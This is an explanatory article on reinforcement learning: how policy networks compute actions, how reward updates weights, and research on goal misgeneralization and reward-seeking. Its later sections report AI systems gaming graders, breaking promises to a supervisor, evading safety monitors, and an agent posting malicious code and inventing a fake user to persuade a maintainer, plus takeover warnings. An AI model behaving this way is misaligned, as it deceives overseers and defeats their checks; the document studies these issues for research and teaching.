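# Neural network policies trained by reinforcement learning, and how far their goals can be identified

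## What a learned policy is and where its goal might be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, to control robots and to train language models. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. In most modern agents, a neural network computes the policy through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using constants called weights that are set during training. The designers write the reward, but nobody writes a goal into the finished network, so its goal has to be inferred from the agent's behaviour or from the numbers inside the network.

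### A world of nine squares

In a simple example, a mouse starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and a piece of cheese lies at the top right. The mouse's actions are up, right and down; leaving out "left" keeps the sums short. A move into the outer wall leaves the mouse where it is. An episode, one run from start to finish, ends when the mouse reaches the cheese.

The state is the full condition of the world at one moment, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives. In this grid the agent observes the whole state, so s can stand for both. If it observed only the adjoining squares, some different states would look identical, and a policy without memory would have to treat them alike.

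The reward is the number that the training process assigns to a step: 1 for the step that reaches the cheese, 0 for every other. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest route to the cheese takes four moves, so with γ = 0.9 a mouse that follows it earns 0.9³ = 0.729. Without the discount, the mouse would earn the same amount however long it took to reach the cheese.

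A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a for each observation s. The value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. For example, the start square has a value of 0.729 under a policy that always takes a shortest route, but only about 0.39 under one that picks among the three moves at random.

The same terms also apply to much larger agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) use them to describe grid worlds of up to 15 by 15 squares, in which a language model takes the place of the mouse.

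### One forward pass

A network takes numbers as input, so the observation must be encoded as numbers. Eighteen are enough here. Nine give the mouse's position, with a 1 for its square and a 0 for every other square, and the other nine give the cheese's position in the same way.

Suppose the network has one middle layer of three units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. These outputs are the network's activations for this observation. With suitable weights, the first unit computes how many rows the cheese lies above the mouse, the second how many rows below, and the third how many columns to the right. At the start the activations are 2, 0 and 2. The last layer computes a score for each action, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Let the score for "up"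 be the first activation, the score for "right" half the third, and the score for "down" twice the second, minus 1. The scores are then 2, 1 and −1.

A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

| Action | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 2 | 7.389 | 0.705 |
| right | 1 | 2.718 | 0.259 |
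| down | −1 | 0.368 | 0.035 |

The program samples an action from these probabilities, moves the mouse, and repeats the process with the new observation. The policy π_θ(a|s) consists entirely of this process, where θ denotes all the weights and biases.

The policy's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 9 would give the same probabilities. The 2 for "up" therefore does not predict two units of reward. It means only that "up" is e times as likely as "right", whose score is 1 lower.

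These weights were chosen by hand so that a reader can follow them, but a trained network's weights are harder to follow. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every place in an image. The policy does the same kind of arithmetic, but none of its numbers are labelled as having to do with cheese.

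### A program with its goal in the code

Older game programs are easier to read. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a chess position for White with a formula that begins:

f = (White's material) − (Black's material)

The program scores a side's material as 200 points for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The simplest version tries every legal move and plays the one that leads to the highest f. A deeper version assumes that Black will choose the reply that makes f lowest, and picks the move that leaves f highest after that reply. In Shannon's small example, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so the program plays the first.

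A reader can tell a lot about the program from this formula without watching a game. The program will trade a bishop for a rook, and it will give up a pawn for eleven extra legal moves. If the 9 were changed to −9, the same program would play to lose its queen.

The formula is a stand-in for checkmate, which is what Shannon wanted. Searching to the end of the game would mean examining some 10¹²⁰ variations, so the program has to stop early and estimate. Shannon added checkmate artificially by giving the king a weight larger than everything else combined. A written goal can therefore differ from what its designer wants, but we can read it and compare the two.

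A program that uses search can still be hard to interpret. Stockfish, a free chess engine, still looks ahead move by move, but its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, and neural networks now do all the scoring of positions. The engine no longer has a formula that explains why it scores one position higher than another.

### Agents with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. A model-based agent uses a model to try out courses of action before taking any. Shannon's program does this, using the rules of chess as its model. A model-free agent learns action probabilities or values directly from experience and acts on them.

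The difference between a model-based and a model-free mouse shows when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose the cheese goes bad and now gives a reward of −1. A model-based mouse can update one entry in its model, replan and avoid the cheese immediately. A model-free mouse whose observation hasn't changed has to reach the bad cheese, perhaps many times, before further training makes the trip less likely. Psychologists use this contrast to distinguish goals from habits in animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes one version, in which experimenters move the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, they count that as evidence for a goal representation.

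"Model-free" describes how the designers built and trained the agent. A model-free neural network may still learn to plan internally, even though its designers gave it no world model. Such a network also does not always need new training when the world changes. The mouse's inputs include the cheese's position, so a policy network can respond to a moved cheese on the next step if its weights use those inputs.

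Many model-free agents also have a value output, alongside the action scores, that estimates the return from the current state. It estimates how much reward is coming but doesn't show what the reward is for. For the middle square of the grid, a good estimate is 0.9. That number fits cheese two steps away, but it would fit equally well if the reward were for reaching the corner or touching the wall.

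In agents of this type, the value output does not choose the actions, so an engineer could delete it after training and the mouse would walk exactly as before. The value output can even track something different from the policy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a platform game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The part that chose actions learned to move right, while the part that estimated value learned to track a location.

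### Three meanings of "the agent's goal"

People may use "an agent's goal" to mean its training objective, the quantity that training maximises. For the mouse this is the expected return, which in effect means reaching the cheese quickly. The objective is part of the training process, and once training stops and the weights are fixed, the mouse can run without anyone computing a reward.

Abel and Ho treat reward as a notation for goals, just as a sentence is a notation for a thought. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the ranking of policies it produces. Multiplying every reward in the nine-square world by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the two reward functions express the same goal.

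A training objective can also fail to match what the designer wanted before training begins, because this notation cannot express every goal. Abel and Ho restate a theorem that in any finite world of this kind, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward can express if the reward depends only on the latest step. For example, suppose an agent always reaches the same two junctions in turn, and its designer wants it to turn the same way at both. Let left and right earn l₁ and r₁ at the first junction and l₂ and r₂ at the second, with any discount already included. Then l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂ must each exceed both l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. This is impossible because the two acceptable totals add up to the same sum as the two unacceptable ones.

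A behavioural goal is an outcome that an observer attributes to the agent because doing so predicts its actions. Langosco and colleagues call it the behavioural objective and contrast it with the intended objective. The attribution is a hypothesis, and several hypotheses may fit the same behaviour.

The third thing is a goal representation, which in this field means internal activity that encodes a target and that changes what the agent heads for when altered. Both conditions are needed because a network might encode accurate information about the cheese without that information affecting what the agent heads for.

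The nine-square world is enough to distinguish all of these. If we multiply the hand-built network's scores by ten, it nearly always takes its best move, and the mouse heads for the cheese wherever the cheese is within reach. The network's three units also meet the definition of a goal representation. If, at each step, we copy into them the activations that a cheese at the bottom right would produce, the mouse goes to the bottom right, whatever is really there.

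The cheese is at the top right throughout training, so the nine cheese inputs never change and they add a fixed number to each unit. We can therefore build a twin of the network by setting every cheese weight to zero and adding each unit's fixed number to its bias. The twin gives exactly the same probabilities as the original on every observation in training, so the two earn the same return under any reward on those episodes.

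Suppose we then move the cheese to the bottom right. The original goes right twice and earns 0.9. The twin goes up, continues to the top right corner and earns almost nothing. Although its training objective was the cheese, its behavioural goal is the corner, and no activity inside it encodes where the cheese is. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in unfamiliar situations.

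A policy can also have a behavioural goal without a goal representation. Since the twin's moves depend only on the mouse's own square, a table with nine rows, one for each square, could replace it without changing the behaviour. An observer would still be right to say that the mouse heads for the corner. But the table contains only squares and moves, so it has no entry for the destination that could be edited to name a new one.

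Real networks are more complicated than either twin. Mini and colleagues examined a maze policy trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. Changing a single activation could often send the network to a different part of the maze. So one training objective had produced at least two behavioural goals, and a representation that controlled only part of the behaviour.

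### Why an observer wants to know

We don't really need to talk about goals to describe what the mouse does. The mouse and the cheese can occupy different squares in 72 ways, so someone could feed all 72 observations to the network and record its outputs. Training covers at most eight of these observations, the ones with the cheese at the top right.

That approach quickly fails as worlds grow. The mazes used by Mini and colleagues fit on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, each either wall or open, which allows 2⁶²⁵ patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸, even if most of those are not proper mazes. A tester sees only a tiny fraction of them. "It goes to the cheese" is valuable because it is a short statement that implies something about the policy's behavior in all the rest. Mini and colleagues study goals for this reason, since knowing them should help to predict what a system will do in situations where nobody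 has tried it.

Prediction of this sort depends on choosing the right goal from those that fit the tests, and behaviour can mislead an observer about which one that is. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to reach a target because it lacks the ability, which looks much like not pursuing the target. They also warn that a system with a misaligned goal could pass a safety test because passing serves that goal. They therefore examine their language model's activations as well as its moves.

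## How reward changes the weights of a policy network

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so at first the mouse wanders. In each cycle of training, a program runs some episodes, records the rewards, and shifts every weight a little so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. There may be millions of weights, and the program decides which way to shift each one by using the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected return.

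### Deriving the policy gradient

Let τ stand for one complete episode, a particular sequence of states and actions. The policy produces it with probability P_θ(τ), and it has a return G(τ). The expected return J is then a sum over all possible episodes:

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) G(τ)

Changing the weights doesn't alter the return of a given episode, only how often that episode happens. The gradient (the rate at which J changes with each weight, written ∇J) is therefore

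∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P_θ(τ) G(τ)

This is not yet usable, because nobody can list every possible episode. The next step relies on a fact about logarithms: the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P. So ∇P = P ∇log P, and

∇J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) G(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)

The right-hand side is now an average of G(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) over the episodes that the policy produces, so the program can estimate it by running the policy for several episodes and averaging the results.

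P_θ(τ) still contains the probabilities with which the world moves from one state to the next, which the agent may not know. But P_θ(τ) is a product of these transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the world's terms disappear when we take the derivative. This is why a model-free agent can learn without knowing the transition probabilities.

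An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it. We can therefore weight each action by G_t, the return from that step onward:

∇J(θ) = average of Σ G_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Strictly, discounting multiplies each term by an extra factor γᵗ, but most programs leave it out. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE, the first policy gradient method.

### One update by hand

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and both have a score of 0. Softmax gives each a probability of 0.50. The program samples A, and A earns a reward of 1.

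For softmax, the derivative of log π(A) with respect to A's own score is 1 − π(A), which is 0.5 here. With respect to B's score it is −π(B), or −0.5. The program multiplies these by the reward and by the learning rate, a constant that sets the step size. With a learning rate of 1, the scores become +0.5 and −0.5, and the new probability of A is

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.73

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, and a reward of −1 would have cut it to 0.27. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. If the program samples A again and earns 1 again, the probability rises only to 0.82, because 1 − π(A) has shrunk.

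In a network, the program changes weights rather than scores. It uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the scores to find how much each weight affected them. At the start square, the hand-built mouse network gives "up" a probability of 0.705. If the mouse goes up and then follows a shortest route to the cheese, the return is 0.729. The derivative for the "up" score is 1 − 0.705 = 0.295. The weight from the first unit to that score multiplies an activation of 2, so its derivative is 2 × 0.295 = 0.59. Multiplying this by the return gives a push of 0.43.

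The third unit, which measures how far the cheese lies to the right, also has an activation of 2. Its weight to the "up" score was zero, but that weight gets the same push of 0.43. The second unit's activation was 0, so its weights do not change. The update thus increases the weight from every active unit to the chosen action's score, even if the unit contributed nothing to that score.

### Baselines and critics

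REINFORCE favors better actions on average, but a single update can make the better action much less likely. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0.9, starting again from equal scores. If the program samples B, the scores become −0.45 and +0.45, and the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Over many samples A's score still tends to rise, since it gains 0.5 half the time and loses 0.45 the other half. But the average gain is only 0.025, about a twentieth of a typical step.

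The program can remove most of this noise by subtracting a baseline, a fixed number such as 0.95, from each reward before using it. Sampling A then gives 0.05, which raises A's score by 0.025. Sampling B gives −0.05, which lowers B's score by 0.025 and raises A's by the same amount. Both samples now change the scores in the right direction, and the average change is the same as without the baseline.

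The average stays the same because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. For any baseline b that doesn't depend on the action,

Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The usual baseline is the value function. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Take a mouse in the middle square, under a policy that always follows a shortest route. The state's value is 0.9. If the mouse steps down instead, it lands three moves from the cheese, where the value is 0.81. The advantage of that step is

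reward + γ × next value − current value = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171

Negative advantages make an action less likely, so the mouse learns to avoid this step even though it still reaches the cheese afterwards.

These values are not given in advance, so the network's value output learns to estimate them from the returns the agent collects. This arrangement is called actor-critic, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value estimate. During training, the critic helps set the size and sign of every update. When the critic's estimate is used only as a baseline, a poor estimate only adds noise. In the formula above, however, the critic's estimate of the next state's value also stands in for rewards the agent has not yet received, so an error in that estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction.

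### PPO and GRPO

Running episodes takes time, so engineers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, though, the batch comes from a policy that no longer quite exists. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, handles this by tracking how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For each action in the batch it computes the ratio

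ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and it maximises the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has reached 1.4, the first term is 2.8 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective is 2.4. Raising the ratio further would not change the objective, so the action contributes no gradient.

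With an advantage of −2 and the same ratio, the terms are −2.8 and −2.4. The minimum, −2.8, still depends on the ratio, so the gradient lowers the action's probability again. The clip only stops changes that have already gone far enough in the favoured direction. In the two-action example, the rise from 0.50 to 0.73 gave a ratio of 1.46. PPO would stop raising the probability once it passed 0.60, although one large step could still overshoot.

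Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clip and drops the critic. They designed it for language models, where the observation is the text so far and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The program samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

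If one answer in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. When only the final answer earns reward, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistaken line, the update therefore makes that line more likely too. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group's rewards don't change the weights.

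### Learning from a search

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, trains its policy to match the results of a search, without multiplying anything by a reward. Its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search tries out many lines of play, mostly through moves that the network rates highly or that lead to promising positions. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities toward the share of tries that each move received, and its estimate of who will win toward the result of the game.

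Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.50 each, and the search uses 600 of its 800 tries on the first move. The targets are then 0.75 and 0.25. The gradient for each score is the target minus the current probability, so with a learning rate of 1 the scores move from 0 to +0.25 and −0.25, and the first move's probability rises to 0.62. This happens whether AlphaZero wins or loses that game. The result affects the value estimates, which guide the later searches that the policy learns to imitate.

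### What this means for someone inspecting the network

In REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, reward is a number in the training program that scales each update. It is normally not an input to the policy, and none of the mouse network's eighteen inputs carries it. The finished network's weights are the result of many small adjustments and need not contain anything that resembles the reward function. Some facts about the reward never affect the weights. Under GRPO, for example, rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0.

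Each adjustment depends on how a weight affected the probability of the action, not on why the action succeeded, so credit goes to every computation that contributed, relevant or not. Over many episodes the irrelevant contributions tend to cancel out, but only if training includes cases where they differ from the relevant ones. In the nine-square world, the input for "cheese at the top right" is always 1, like the constant input that a bias multiplies, so that input's weight and the bias get identical updates throughout training.

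A policy usually doesn't observe its reward, but there are exceptions. Some designers feed the previous reward back in as an input. A language model working as a coding agent may be able to open the script that will grade its work, and it has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

### The argument that agents do not aim at reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that the training methods described above don't produce "reward optimizers" by default. Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The essay disputed an assumption many researchers once held, that a capable enough agent trained on reward would come to want reward and might take control of whatever dispenses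 it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which recognise the rubbish and guide the arm. It doesn't strengthen a plan to press the button unless the robot has already acted on such a plan. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will still choose its actions with the computations that training built, which concern rubbish. It may avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer puts rubbish away.

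In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest return, but they assume that it tries every action in every situation. Real agents don't do this, just as a person can choose not to try every drug.

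Turner did not rule out reward optimizers, and allowed that intelligent agents may care about reward to a lesser degree. The essay covers only model-free policy gradient methods in detail. Turner doubted that AlphaZero-style search would change the conclusion, but thought this might depend on how much of an agent's computation is search. The essay also left open what happens when training starts from a language model.

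### The case that they may

Language models are the hardest case for Turner's argument. In a later essay, Turner withdrew one part of it, the claim that an agent would settle on other aims before it had any concept of reward. A language model already has that concept when reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason from the start about what the grader will check. The update strengthens that reasoning if it leads to a higher score.

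Training on many kinds of task also encourages reward-seeking, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define as a model representing its grader and letting its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a trick for sorting lists helps only when the task is to sort lists. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives this as a reason to expect more reward-seeking as companies scale up reinforcement learning. Graders also make mistakes, and when they do, a model that aims for a high grade will outscore one that does what the developers intended.

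*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For example, suppose success adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 5. An agent that respects the rule and succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average. One that breaks the rule, succeeds 90% of the time and gets caught 10% of the time earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Training will then favour breaking the rule, and further training may make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that this teaches an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want. But the analysis concerns which behaviour earns more reward, and an agent could learn that behaviour without aiming for reward.

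Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reported in *Sock puppets* (2026) for Forbes Australia. Christiano thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells in *Driverless* (2026). According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, said that training gives AI systems an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

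In Christiano's example, the UK AI Security Institute set a Claude agent a challenge. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. This doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because an agent trying to complete the challenge might do the same without considering a score. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a more relevant remark from the lectures, in which Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

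According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

Reward hacking means finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Language models often do this, but Turner argues in a later essay that it is not evidence that they optimize for reward. An agent may have learned the shortcut as a habit, or may treat passing the tests as the task. Even written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous, since "reward" can be shorthand for doing well.

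A fall in cheating would also be ambiguous. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Models would cheat less if they had come to share their developers' aims, or if they sought reward from graders that had become better at catching them.

The two views predict different behaviour when a model learns that its grader rewards something different from what its developers want. A model that aims at what its developers intend should follow the developers, and one that aims at reward should follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built an experiment to test these predictions. They taught a model the grader's preference by training it further on thousands of invented articles,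 memos and transcripts that described the preference as fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because the model might have recognised the conflict as a test and given the answer it thought the testers wanted.

The researchers made two copies of each model. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each style appeared. The documents had to name two opposed parties because, in early trials with one party, a model that had learned only that EU law favours a style inferred that OpenAI's leadership must favour it too.

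The main test used four checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as the run went on. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to anybody's preferences. The increase in siding with the grader was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

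A second experiment made honesty the point of conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could only finish the task by using it. This is how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from the model lying less when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that any honesty in the late checkpoint depends largely on what it expects to earn reward.

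Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

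These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to its grader. But they come from one company's training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reported a training-course project that tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

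A system must also do more to refute Turner's prediction than to meet their definition of reward-seeking. After only ordinary reinforcement learning, it must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by rewriting the grading code. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. Turner also proposes a stricter test, which a model would pass if it behaved this way without ever having read anything about AI. That would rule out the possibility that it was acting out stories about machines that crave reward.

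Researchers could also measure the pressure toward reward-seeking during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a given trait more common. If reward-seeking grew because it received higher advantages, that would support the argument from broad training, but growth without that pressure would need another explanation.

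Neither Turner's 70% threshold nor the document method shows why a model seeks the grader's approval. Approval might be a goal in itself, or a means of avoiding modification and protecting some other goal. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present and has power over the model. In the second case, the model has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect its other goal, but that situation is hard to stage convincingly in a test.

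## Why a training reward does not settle what the agent pursues

An agent's goal can be in doubt even if the agent knows nothing about graders. This is true even of an agent with only two weights, if two things always occur together in training and the agent gets the same reward whichever one it follows.

### Two cues and one reward

Suppose that during training a mouse's food always has a smell and always sits under a bright lamp. The smell reaches the network as an input of 1 and the lamp as an input of 2. The network combines them into one score for approaching:

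score = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2

Staying put has a fixed score of 0. Both weights start at 0, so at first the mouse approaches half the time. When it does, it earns a reward of 1, and REINFORCE raises each weight by the learning rate × 0.5 × that weight's input. With a learning rate of 0.2, w₁ rises to 0.1 and w₂ to 0.2. The factor of 0.5 shrinks in later updates, but the inputs are always 1 and 2, so w₂ stays exactly twice w₁.

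Suppose training stops when the weights reach 1 for the smell and 2 for the lamp. The score is then 1 + 4 = 5, and the mouse approaches the food more than 99% of the time. An experimenter then puts the smell in one place and the lamp in another. The place with the smell scores 1 × 1 = 1, and the place with the lamp scores 2 × 2 = 4. The lamp's greater strength raises its score in two ways, because it made the weight grow faster during training and it also multiplies that weight. With a gap of 3, softmax gives a 95% chance that the mouse goes to the lamp.

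Other weights would have earned just as much reward. Weights of 5 and 0 also give a score of 5 but produce a mouse that follows only the smell, while weights of 0 and 2.5 produce one that follows only the lamp. Like the two networks in the nine-square world, these mice behave identically in training.

Earlier training also affects what the mouse pursues. If it had left the smell's weight at 3 and the lamp's at 0, the same updates would raise them to 3.4 and 0.8 by the time the score reached 5. The smell alone would then score 3.4 and the lamp alone 1.6, so the mouse would usually go to the smell.

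### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train agents on modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels, so it had to learn skills that also worked on new ones.

In CoinRun, the platform game with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to earn the coin's 10 points. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, which suggests the coin attracted it slightly.

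Researchers trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. Agents trained with a larger region were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still favoured the corner unless the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues later examined the activations of agents trained in this way.

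In the third game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because the agent has to pick up a key before it can earn any reward.

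Langosco and colleagues used two tests to show that the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different things. Across 950 images, the value output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value output peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

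### A correct reward is not enough

The reward in these games was what the designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization by this from specification gaming, in which the designers write a reward function that rewards something they don't want. Fixing the reward solves specification gaming but doesn't help when an agent has learned the wrong goal from correct rewards.

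In one example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count that as a failure of capability, because the agent no longer pursued anything competently.

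A change in the length of an episode can be enough to expose an unintended goal. In another game used by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no reward themselves. The agents were trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples.

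Language models can fail in a similar way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then calculated a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

### How chance picks the cue

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

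Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it using either one. Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

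An agent that appeared to care about shape could therefore have been using the green grid. The seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels, also affected which grid an agent came to rely on. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to a red line.

Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who tested just a few agents trained this way would probably not see one like it.

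### Training on one goal after another

In the two-cue example, both the strength of a cue and the agent's earlier training affected which cue the agent followed. Brown and Young (2026) studied both effects on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents see a picture of an 8-by-8 maze containing one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1.

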